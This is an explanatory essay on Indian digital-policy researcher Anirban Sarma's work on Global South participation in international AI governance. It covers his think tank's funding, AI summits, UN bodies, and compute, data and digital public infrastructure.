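# Anirban Sarma on the Global South in international AI governance

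## Who Anirban Sarma is and what he has written on AI

Anirban Sarma is an Indian researcher on digital policy. He directs the Digital Societies Initiative at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. Part of his recent work is on the international governance of artificial intelligence, specifically who writes the rules and for whom. Governments have argued over these rules since 2023 at a series of AI summits and at the United Nations, while a small number of mostly American or Chinese companies built the technology. Sarma believes developing countries should help write the rules.

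Several terms recur in Sarma's work. The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, a political grouping with no fixed membership. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Digital public infrastructure (DPI), which is closer to Sarma's speciality, means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and businesses build their services. India's DPI includes Aadhaar for identity, the Unified Payments Interface for instant payments, and a framework through which people consent to share their personal data. *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure* (Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma, 2025) uses the common comparison with a railway, in which the state lays the track and public and private operators run trains on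 it.

Sarma came to AI late, after working on media and access to information. He has master's degrees in English literature from Jadavpur University in Kolkata and in media and communications from the London School of Economics. He then spent more than eight years at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. According to his World Economic Forum profile, he designed and managed projects there on media development and access to information in Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Later he ran international outreach and communications for the National Digital Library of India, a project of the education ministry. An older Observer Research Foundation biography, from his time as deputy director of the Kolkata office, lists online safety, digital health, the future of work and DPI among his subjects, but not AI. The foundation's current biography includes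 AI. He writes about it as a specialist in digital development, not as an engineer or a lawyer.

His most visible international role was as a chair of the digital affairs task force of Think20 (T20), the network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies. He held the role during India's G20 presidency in 2023 and again during Brazil's in 2024. Such task forces send non-binding recommendations to governments.

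### ORF, its donors and its partners

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) was founded in 1990. It first focused on India's domestic reforms and later turned to foreign policy and global partnerships. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its donors, describes it as independent and nonpartisan. In 2026, MacArthur gave ORF $50,000 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities.

The think tank publishes its income every quarter. According to the Observer Research Foundation's *Domestic contributions received*, Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that owns India's largest mobile network, gave 225 million rupees (about $2.7 million) between April 2024 and March 2025. That was 61% of ORF's declared domestic contributions for the year, or about 41% of all declared contributions when those in the Observer Research Foundation's *Foreign contributions received* are included. Reliance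 gave core funding, which covers an institution's general running costs, while every other domestic donor that year paid for particular projects. Reliance companies gave core funding in 35 of the 36 quarters from April 2016 to March 2025.

The Indian government's direct contribution is much smaller. In the year to March 2025, the Ministry of External Affairs gave 15.5 million rupees in project funding, around 4% of the domestic total. It had given 52 million the year before, which overlapped with India's G20 presidency. The Indian arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, gave over five times as much as the ministry in the year to March 2025. Foreign donors include the US State Department, the British Foreign Office, Google and Microsoft. The Gates Foundation is now the largest foreign donor, and supplied nearly two thirds of the declared foreign money in the year to March 2026.

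ORF and Reliance have personal and working ties as well as financial ones. ORF's honorary treasurer, Jagannatha Kumar, is chief executive of Reliance Foundation, the conglomerate's charitable arm, according to the Observer Research Foundation's page on its trustees. In May 2026 ORF and Reliance Foundation (2026) released a joint study of a decade of development work in 3,000 villages. ORF also organises events with the government. In December 2022 it worked with the Indian G20 Secretariat and the foreign ministry on a meeting about data and development, which drew more than 600 people, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Data for Development*.

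The same partners took part in ORF's preparations for the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) lists 22 events that ORF held beforehand. Reliance Foundation was a partner in two of them, the foreign ministry in two more, and Indian diplomatic missions in another two, in Geneva and Paris. The other partners were mostly universities, think tanks and conference organisers.

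ORF's list of donors cannot show whether any of them changed what its researchers wrote. ORF takes money from Google, Microsoft and Facebook's Indian subsidiary, yet Sarma has co-written a book arguing that states should regulate such companies, which suggests that ORF's researchers do not simply write what their funders would like. His accounts of Indian public programmes call for more caution, because he praises Aadhaar and the government's digital policy while working at an institution that the foreign ministry helps to fund and regularly works with. Claims about how well those programmes perform therefore need outside evidence.

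### His texts in order of date

Most of Sarma's many publications on digital subjects have little to do with AI. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF)'s Bangla-language list of his articles includes pieces on broadband, health identity numbers and farm technology. The dates of his articles can be confusing because ORF often publishes translations weeks or months after the English originals.

The earliest relevant text is *India will prioritise data for development at G20*, which Sarma wrote with Samir Saran, ORF's president, for the *Hindustan Times*. It was published on 14 December 2022, the day after the meeting that ORF had helped to organise. Sarma and Saran report on that meeting without mentioning ORF's part in it, and they credit several data programmes to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision of a digital India. They discuss AI mainly as a tool for reviving old datasets and producing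 new ones. The article shows what they wanted from the G20 on data and how warmly they regarded government policy, but it is of little use on AI rules.

Five months later, Sarma and Debosmita Sarkar, then a junior fellow at ORF, published *Using Data to Advance the 2030 Agenda* (2023), a policy brief for the G20. The brief went to the T20 task force that Sarma was chairing, so it is part of his advisory work as well as his research.

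Sarma also wrote two texts alone. *Imagining 2024*, an Observer Research Foundation (ORF) article on the spread of digital public infrastructure (DPI) to other countries, is dated 19 December 2023 in ORF's listing. A few months later, he reworked it as an essay for ORF's *Raisina Chronicles 2024*, a volume connected with the Raisina Dialogue, the annual foreign-policy conference in New Delhi. These two texts are the best sources for Sarma's own views, separate from his co-authors', but he discusses AI only in the last paragraph of each, where he suggests that data from DPI could help train AI models as long as privacy and security are protected.

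Saran and Sarma's book *GeoTechnoGraphy* (2025) covers a broader subject, how digital platforms have changed the relation between territory, identity and political power. Penguin's summary of the 328-page book focuses on surveillance, distrust of institutions and the concentration of power in a few technology companies, and does not mention AI. *Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, a review in the journal of CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank on international relations, gives a fuller account. According to the review, Saran and Sarma want states to regulate the large technology companies, and they offer India's DPI as a working alternative that would widen the Global South's access to technology. The reviewer finds the proposal compelling but incomplete, because past decisions by states gave the big companies their strength, so a contest between states and companies is also a contest among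 states. That objection matters for AI because the leading companies are in two rival countries.

In July 2025 Sarma returned to DPI as one of the three editors of *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure*, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop in Bangalore. Other people wrote the three main chapters, one of which contains a warning that DPI can sometimes shut out competition and create new monopolies. This is some evidence that Sarma does not keep criticism of the Indian model out of the books he edits. Srinivasan and colleagues explain in their introduction that the editors wrote the concluding chapter, which covers the intersection of AI and DPI.

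Sarma comes closest to a statement of his own on AI governance in the technology chapter of *ORF Global Quarterly*, a survey of trends for 2026. ORF credits the chapter to Sarma "with" four colleagues, which makes him the lead author. In *Technology*, Sarma, Bag and colleagues write that AI safety and regulation "will remain crucial" while attention moves towards the uses and effects of AI. They also expect the Global South to gain a more prominent voice in governance. This is a forecast rather than an argument that these countries ought to be heard more, and the published excerpt contains more prediction than argument.

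### How the Countdown report came about

*Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, published in February 2026 just before the summit, contains far more on what developing countries should do. It is also the hardest of these texts to attribute to Sarma, who is its third author after Siddharth Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes, both of ORF Middle East.

The authors drew on the series of 22 events, which ran from August 2025 to January 2026. Eight took place in India, seven in the United States and Europe, four in Africa and three in the Gulf. None took place in Latin America, South-East Asia or the Pacific, a real gap in a text that describes a "distinctly Global South-oriented AI agenda". Officials, company staff, academics and people from civil society attended. The authors sorted what they heard into seven themes, from which they drew seven recommendations. The themes were development, inclusion,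 skills, governance and trust, sustainability, the link between AI and DPI, and international cooperation.

Yadav and colleagues describe the result as a compilation of takeaways from the events. They don't name speakers or count votes, so a reader cannot tell how many people supported a point or who disagreed. Who is credited also varies considerably from one recommendation to the next.

| Recommendation | Whom the authors credit |
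|---|---|
| Govern AI for trust and resilience, not by fixed compliance rules alone | Discussions at the events, followed by the authors' own advice |
| Build local data protection to curb the extraction of data from the Global South | "Several discussions", followed by the authors' own advice |
| Invest in AI skills and in people who combine them with other expertise | Mostly nobody; discussions for one point |
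| Use India's large population of users to help define global standards for deployment | Nobody |
| Make open DPI a foundation for AI | Unnamed people who "strongly recommended" India's model |
| Plan AI together with energy and water | Discussions at the events, followed by the authors' own advice |
| Form coalitions of middle powers and Global South states | Participants, "across conversations" |

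Anirban Sarma was probably willing to put his name to the seven recommendations as a list, but he may not have thought of each one or be ready to defend it in that form, so it would be a mistake to quote them as his individual opinions. Several begin as reports of what other people said, and nothing in the text shows which of the three authors drafted which part. The authors did select from the proposals made in the discussions. A meeting in Cairo proposed a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund, and one in Johannesburg proposed an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, the body that monitors the global financial system. All three proposals appear in the summary of the discussions, but none appear in the recommendations.

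The recommendation about India's users reads most like the authors' own view, since they credit no participant with any of it. They advise India to become the world's "use-case capital" and not to chase a frontier-model race "it need not win". The first phrase closely follows one that the top civil servant in India's IT ministry used in January 2026, and in their introduction the authors cite the news story that reported it. ORF's researchers may simply agree with the ministry, but their advice on this point is hard to distinguish from official policy.

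Sarma argues that developing countries should help set the standards for AI in coalitions with middle powers, meaning technologically significant countries other than the United States and China, such as India, Brazil and Japan. He also argues that developing countries should keep more control of their data and build AI on digital public infrastructure (DPI). In his view, AI's potential to help development matters as well as its safety. He has made the link between DPI and AI in work under his name alone, and the other arguments in work with co-authors. He and his co-authors credit the call for coalitions to participants at ORF's events.

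## Who makes international AI rules: his case for including developing countries

Sarma has not set out his case for including developing countries as a formal argument, but its steps are clear enough from the work he has signed with others:

1. AI affects people in every country, including countries that build none of it.
2. A few governments and companies write most of the rules.
3. Rules written without the other countries fit them badly, and those countries have little reason to accept them as legitimate.
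4. Developing countries should therefore help write the rules.

Sarma and his co-authors rely mostly on the argument that AI rules should fit the countries adopting them. Yadav and colleagues report that panels in Barcelona and Johannesburg warned against importing other countries' regulations wholesale. The panellists wanted rules that match actual harms and that small firms can afford to follow. In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) had already argued more broadly that international AI governance reflects the assumptions of well-resourced countries and needs to consider a wider range of harms.

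Other writers make the point about legitimacy more than Sarma does. Podar (2025), writing with young campaigners from eight countries, argues that including the Global South makes AI governance both more effective and more legitimate. These two reasons call for different remedies. A government could improve badly fitting rules by consulting the people they affect, but consultation doesn't answer a complaint about legitimacy, because those people still have no share in the decision.

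Others have made these arguments too. In June 2023, ORF published a Boston Global Forum brief, *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance*, which called on the G20 to give the Global South a larger role in AI governance.

### The UK, Seoul and Paris summits

Yadav and colleagues write that participation in the AI summits grew from 28 states in the UK in 2023 to more than 100 in Paris in 2025. The 2023 figure is right. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the opportunities and risks of frontier models. The Paris figure is for attendance only. About 60 countries signed the summit's statement, which the United States and the UK refused to sign.

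Yadav and colleagues give no figure for Seoul, where the numbers fell. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as parties to the leaders' declaration. The list does not include India or any other developing country, unless one counts Singapore, which is wealthy. Ministers from a wider group met the next day and agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China and Brazil, which had signed in the UK, did not sign it.

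| Summit text | Countries that signed, besides the EU | Of these, from the Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 11 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 | 0 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | 10 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | Roughly a third |

The right-hand column includes China and the Gulf states, which some people would leave out, and excludes Singapore, South Korea, Israel and Türkiye. By this count, more developing countries signed in Paris than in the UK, but their share of the signatories did not grow because many more European countries also signed. The African Union's executive arm signed in Paris too. The total number of signatories rose again with the New Delhi summit in February 2026, whose declaration had been signed by 92 countries by March, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance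 from Outcomes to Impact* (2026).

So Sarma and his co-authors are right that participation widened, but it did not widen steadily, and attendance figures exaggerate the change.

### GPAI, the UN advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

Sarma does not appear to have published anything under his own name about the other main bodies, but their records are directly relevant to his argument.

Fifteen members, including India, founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 as an intergovernmental group to support research and practical projects on responsible AI. It cannot make binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted India as one of only four Global South countries among GPAI's 29 members, or five including Mexico. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members agreed to form a combined partnership with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich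 democracies. The new partnership began with 44 countries, according to GPAI, and is open to developing countries that commit to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. New members therefore commit to principles that others wrote, although the G20, which includes India, Brazil and Indonesia, had endorsed very similar ones in 2019.

The most quoted number in this debate comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB). Secretary-General António Guterres set up the body in October 2023 with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, who served as individuals. They checked which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, GPAI and the first two AI summits. Only the seven G7 members had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global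 South, had joined none.

That is strong evidence that a few countries were writing the rules, or at least the declarations that precede them. It doesn't mean that 118 countries had no part in AI governance. The sample left out the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that every UNESCO member adopted in 2021. HLAB also made its count before the Paris and New Delhi summits, so the number of countries outside every initiative would be lower today.

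HLAB recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, and a fund and other support for countries with few resources. It did not recommend a new international agency. UN member states included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a legally non-binding agreement they adopted in September 2024. In it, governments called for "a balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to governing AI. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, quoted this to the UN when asking for a proper role for civil society. South Centre expects governments to review the Compact in 2027.

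### The scientific panel and the first Global Dialogue

Governments took until August 2025 to agree on the terms for the two new bodies. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States cast one of the two votes against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elected Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada as co-chairs. The panel assesses existing research and has no authority to set rules.

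The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas from the state of the science to human rights and the economy. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), panel members acknowledged that by the time evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, argued that the report confirmed developing countries' long-standing complaint that a few countries hold most of the computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise.

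The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It is open to every UN member, and delegations from 163 countries came, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government took part. This turnout is a much better measure of how far the UN has widened participation than anything from the summits, since 28 countries backed the Bletchley Declaration.

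The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no binding decisions. They saw governments converging on four points, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop and govern AI.
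- Human rights, and particularly the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost anyone, including Sarma, could agree with all four. Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the next Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### Rival approaches to regulation

The UN process has not brought national policies much closer together. Sarma and colleagues predicted a "defining yet fragmented phase" for AI governance in 2026 and compared four approaches.

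| Approach | Form | What Sarma and colleagues emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS leaders' statement, 2025 | Political statement | Cooperation, sovereignty, development, and safeguards for rights and personal data |
| India's AI governance guidelines, 2025 | Guidance without a dedicated AI law | Trust, people first, responsible innovation, fairness, accountability and safety |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Government policy plan | Deregulation, innovation and American leadership |
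| EU AI Act | Binding law | Strict duties that rise with risk; some observers fear for innovation |

They wrote that the EU AI Act "enters into force in August 2026", but it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly to lighten the burden on companies. The contrast they drew between a strict Europe and a permissive United States was therefore already weakening at the time.

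India has been moving in the opposite direction. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that by September 2026 India's government was saying the country may need a dedicated AI law. Pattanaik wants that law to tie duties to risk, as the EU's does, and to hold the state to the same standard as business.

Sarma and colleagues treat the BRICS statement and the Indian guidelines as "seminal articulations" of the Global South's position. The BRICS leaders said that global governance should meet the needs of all countries, as quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025), and supported each country's right to build its own research capacity and "foster technological autonomy", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*. However, BRICS includes China, which Sarma and colleagues name as one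 of the two countries that dominate AI, and Russia, which few people would place in the Global South. The Indian guidelines were written by a single government. Neither document is therefore strong evidence of what countries such as Kenya, Bolivia or Fiji want.

### The proposal for middle-power coalitions

The Countdown report proposes coalitions whose middle powers would include India, Australia, Japan, Brazil and South Africa. The partners would set standards and develop AI systems together, and make their supply chains less fragile. According to the report, the United States tends to control the most advanced computing technology, while China largely controls access to minerals that electronics makers need, so either could limit what other countries can build. A coalition would give its members some protection against such limits.

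This reasonably explains why a country like India would want allies, and it doesn't require the members to agree about everything. It is less clearly a plan for including the countries that HLAB found had joined none of the initiatives. Japan belongs to the G7 and had joined all seven. Australia is a rich country that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Brazil, India and South Africa are in the G20. A poorer country that joined them would gain stronger partners, but it could still end up adopting standards they had drafted.

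### Whether attendance brings influence

Critics of the summits doubt that wider attendance has changed who decides. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* compares many of the meetings to trade shows and argues that groups outside government and business still have little power over agendas or outcomes. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, note that the New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants but still faced criticism for excluding civil society. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) asks what the signatures of 88 countries, the total at the time, mean for governance led by the Global South.

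South Centre gives the best reply. It accepts that the presence of developing countries has often been symbolic, and asks organisers to spend money on changing that. Small delegations need financial and technical help to follow negotiations spread across many bodies. South Centre also wants the third and later Dialogues held in the Global South, because travel and visas make Geneva and New York difficult for many participants. The G77 asked for travel support in April 2026, before the first Dialogue met.

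There is some evidence that developing countries influence the agenda. The Dialogue's co-chairs choose its main topics and write its summary, so El Salvador's position as co-chair is more than ceremonial. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that usually dominate. El Salvador's co-chair spoke of governments "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the final summary included the gaps in infrastructure and skills that the G77 had raised in January. There is less evidence of influence over rules. After the New Delhi summit, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to the Dialogue to show whether the summit's principles would become enforceable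 standards, but in July they did not.

### Whether India speaks for the Global South

A developing country with real influence may still use it for its own benefit, and Indian institutions are often open about this. Vijayakumar, writing for RIS, a New Delhi think tank linked to the foreign ministry, argues that an India-led model of AI governance may serve the Global South best. Diplomatist's *Responsible AI Global Governance* treats India as the group's de facto leader. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from an Indian defence institute, recommends that the summit's outcomes suit India's strategic interests. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was chairing a meeting of Global South countries at the UN in September 2026 when he warned that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026).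 The Countdown report's advice that India export its AI applications across the Global South would also benefit Indian companies.

The countries India might represent do not all want the same things, and neither do their citizens. Uruguay delivered the G77's joint statement in Geneva, which does not mention human rights. In its national statement, Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Civil society groups from developing countries went much further, calling for two measures the G77 did not request. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that they want a binding treaty on corporate abuses and a global moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition and spyware.

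EJIL: Talk! offers the strongest reply, although it is not defending India. It finds governments divided over human rights and vague about basic principles of governance, but it also finds a recurring theme that could lead to real commitments: universal access to AI and the capacity to govern it. Vijayakumar also finds common ethical ground in the AI policies of nine Global South states. Only one, Mauritius, is African, and none is among the poorest countries, so that finding needs some caution.

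Developing countries' common interest in access justifies negotiating together on access, but it doesn't give India a mandate on surveillance or corporate liability, where they disagree. If anything, those disagreements strengthen Sarma's case for including developing countries and weaken the case for a leader, because countries that want different things each need a seat. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) similarly insists that all countries take part and that UN member states remain at the centre.

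### Whether small coalitions work better than the UN

At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, Bella Wilkinson argued that governments cannot reach universal consensus on AI in the current political climate. She thought coalitions could still reach partial agreement on urgent issues, and that countries with few resources might pool their computing power. Some evidence supports her view. The ten governments and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul also backed a network of AI safety institutes, which first met within six months but had only one African member, Kenya. The UN, by contrast, took almost a year after adopting the Compact just to agree how its panel and Dialogue would work.

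South Centre replies that small groups are part of the problem, because each new forum brings its own agenda and meetings, and the overlap has sidelined developing countries' priorities. It considers the Compact's UN mandate the most practical basis for cooperation that includes everyone. Participants in a workshop that fed into Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* also worried about a "dense patchwork of initiatives". South Centre's reply is good on legitimacy but weaker on speed, particularly with the United States opposed to the scientific panel.

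The two routes can work together. Small groups could test standards and take them to the UN for wider discussion, and EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare regulatory approaches and perhaps make them compatible. That would also be the most natural way to fit the middle-power coalition into Sarma's larger case. But it would meet his standard only if countries outside the coalition could change a draft before its members had settled it. Yadav and colleagues do not explain how those countries would get that chance.

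## Computing power, data and public digital systems: what he says developing countries need

A developing country can gain a say in AI rules and still rely on a few foreign companies for every model its people use. To build or adapt models itself, it needs computing power and data. Sarma has written about data for years but very little about computing power, and most of what he has written on it under his own name reports what other people said at ORF's events.

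### Who owns the compute

Of the AI compute installed since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. All other countries, including Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe, share the remaining 18%. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

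New data centres in developing countries don't necessarily give those countries more control. If an American company opens one in Mumbai, the added computing power counts towards India's share when measured by location, but towards the company's when measured by ownership.

*Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress, gives figures for the capacity of co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their servers. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of this capacity, upper-middle-income countries such as China and Brazil had 18%, lower-middle-income countries such as India and Nigeria had 5%, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. The bank calls its figures indicative because companies keep many details secret.

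Developing countries are getting more data centres. Emerging markets have built almost 3,000, according to *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* by IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm. The United States alone has 5,427, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

### What renting costs

A country without its own chips can rent them over the internet. Renting makes sense for most organisations because it needs little money up front and they can rent more when they're busy. But the World Bank warns that renting gets expensive for large, long projects. Providers also charge for moving large amounts of data out, and customers who have built on a provider's services can find it hard to leave.

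Chip rental prices vary by chip and contract. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour for each high-end chip, a university team would pay about $115,000 to rent 64 chips for 30 days, and a company would pay about $54 million to rent 10,000 chips for three months. A donor might cover the university's bill, but few developing countries would risk $54 million on training one model.

Poorer countries rent very little computing power. The World Bank estimates that the United States sells 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023 only 2% of those American exports went to lower-middle-income countries, and almost none to low-income ones. These countries presumably face obstacles besides not owning chips, or they would rent much more computing power.

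### The complaint about data

People in developing countries produce data whenever they post, search or upload a photo. Foreign companies collect some of this data, train models on it and sell access to those models, sometimes to businesses in the same countries. Those customers produce more data, which can help improve the next model. Yadav and colleagues conclude from several discussions that developing countries risk becoming "mere data suppliers" while still depending on models built elsewhere. *Cairo Forum 2* (2025), the Egyptian think tank ECES's record of its annual conference, lists "mass data extraction" among the risks raised in a session in which Sarma took part.

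The complaint is convincing about who earns the money, but what the countries lose is less clear, because data isn't used up like oil or copper. After a company copies Kenyan web pages, a Kenyan company could still train on them if it had the compute. The countries mostly lose income and bargaining power.

Many developing countries also have too little data. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact* (2025), a speaker on Togo named the lack of datasets as one of three obstacles to AI there, along with infrastructure and skills. Sarma and Sarkar had noted in 2023 that development data leaves out some groups altogether. A law restricting data collection would not help a language that has hardly any text online. The rules on who may use data, and on what terms, therefore matter more than how much of it leaves the country.

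### From open data to control over data

Sarma's emphasis has shifted since India's G20 year. In their December 2022 Hindustan Times article, Saran and Sarma mainly wanted governments to open up their data, which "must be emancipated from its current silos". They welcomed an Indian plan to give AI developers anonymised public datasets for training. They saw a conflict between data sovereignty (a country's control over its own data) and a shared global pool, and proposed reciprocity so that countries could both share data and benefit from it.

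Five months later, Sarma and Sarkar made eight proposals to the G20, including minimum standards for protecting development data, model contracts for sending it across borders, a central repository of open datasets and a Global Data Innovation Fund. They attributed the gap between North and South to unequal access and capacity, and didn't accuse foreign companies of extracting data. Their repository would have done little to stop extraction, since its datasets would be open to Google as well as to a start-up in Nairobi.

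In his December 2023 article for the Observer Research Foundation, Sarma reported that nine developing countries were working with India on digital identity and that eight had signed agreements for free access to India's systems. This was the article that ended with his suggestion of training AI on DPI data if privacy is protected. (He also put UPI payments at 30 million a day, which is far too low. UPI was handling more than 11 billion a month by then, or over 350 million a day.)

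He was optimistic about how quickly DPI would spread. A year later, Rahul Matthan, an Indian technology lawyer, was more sceptical. In *It's time to take stock of India's DPI globalization drive* (2025), Matthan wrote that agreeing to consider DPI "can hardly be treated as a sign of success", although he also saw clear progress in many countries. In July 2025 Srinivasan and colleagues reported that India's open-source identity platform had helped more than 20 countries. Some caution about the wider literature is also sensible, because T20's *Unpacking DPI* (2023) describes a "substantial amount of advocacy-oriented information" on DPI and notes how loosely people define the term.

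In the Countdown report, DPI becomes an answer to the complaint about extraction. Yadav and colleagues argue that open DPI would produce "locally valuable data at population scale", which developers could use with people's consent, and that small companies could then build AI on the same footing as large ones. In 2022 Sarma wanted more data to be public, but by 2026 he and his co-authors put much more weight on the conditions for using it.

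### An example: spotting a fraudulent payment

Participants at a Dubai roundtable in January 2026 gave fraud detection as an example of AI and DPI working together, according to ORF Middle East's *The DPI Exchange* (2026). Suppose a thief gets a shopkeeper's phone and PIN and tries to send 40,000 rupees to an account opened yesterday. An AI model compares the payment with the shopkeeper's usual pattern and flags it before the money leaves. Each layer of India's DPI could contribute something different to this check.

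| Layer | Indian system | What it supplies | What the user agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Aadhaar | Evidence of who opened the account | An identity check |
| Payments | UPI | Amount, time, sender and recipient | The payment itself |
| Data sharing | Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) | Records from other institutions, where needed | Sharing particular records for a stated purpose |

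Only the last layer involves the user's explicit consent to share data, and a basic fraud check doesn't need that layer. The payment operator can use records it already has, and it has to check everyone, because a fraudster would refuse consent. The example therefore shows AI improving DPI, but it isn't good evidence that DPI can supply consented data for AI.

Lending is a better example. A loan applicant can let a lender see records from another bank, and the lender's model uses them to estimate whether the applicant will repay. Srinivasan and colleagues write that over 100 million people have agreed to share financial data through this system. However, the figure in a news report cited elsewhere in the same volume is 100 million consents. One person can give several consents, so the number of people may be lower.

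Agreeing to share records for a loan is also different from agreeing to let a company train a model on them. Yadav and colleagues recognise this, and want laws to state clearly what consent training requires. India has also been testing a technical safeguard called Confidential Clean Rooms, which Srinivasan and colleagues described as a pilot in 2025. A developer trains a model inside a protected computing environment that controls access to sensitive records, so the developer doesn't need a copy of them.

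DPI also produces only some of the data that AI needs. Payment records suit a model that predicts fraud or credit risk, but a Yoruba chatbot needs Yoruba text and speech, and payment systems record very little of either.

### Who proposed the remedies and who would pay

The Multilingual AI Fund would presumably help fill that gap, while the Global AI Infrastructure Fund would address computing power. Yadav and colleagues attribute both funds to the Cairo roundtable of November 2025. Sarma took part, as did a senior official from India's IT ministry and an adviser to Egypt's technology minister.

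ECES's account of the roundtable, which it hosted with ORF, mentions neither fund, so the funds may have been one participant's idea and not something the meeting agreed on. The account's recommendations include national or open-cloud computing capacity to supplement the global providers, and protected budgets for priority sectors. Yadav and colleagues do not name a sponsor, an amount or a managing institution for either fund.

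A fund for digital public infrastructure (DPI) had a stronger start because it had government backing. According to the Observer Research Foundation (2024), Prime Minister Modi announced a social impact fund called the One Future Alliance in September 2023.

The other remedies depend mostly on national governments. Each country would have to pay to enforce its own data protection law. India offers its digital public infrastructure free to some partners, but a country that adopts it still has to pay for staff, security and maintenance.

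One of India's main aims for the New Delhi summit was already to make the country a place to prove uses of AI. That aim is in tension with the Countdown report's complaint about data. Yadav and colleagues expect Indians to adapt foreign tools as well as build their own. If hundreds of millions of Indians try out foreign models, the owners of those models could learn a great deal from them. India would need rules on who keeps that data, or the plan could increase the data extraction the authors want to stop.

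### India's subsidised chips and its own models

India has done more than most developing countries to give its researchers and start-ups computing power. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 103 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The mission subsidises the rental of chips from private providers. By the end of 2025 it offered about 38,000 chips, at around 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour each. At that price, the university team in the earlier example would pay about $34,000 instead of $115,000. Participants in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies* cited the scheme as an example of wider access.

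The Indian pool is a tiny share of the world's AI computing capacity. Stanford HAI puts global capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Even if every chip in the pool were as powerful as an H100, the pool would be about 0.2% of that total.

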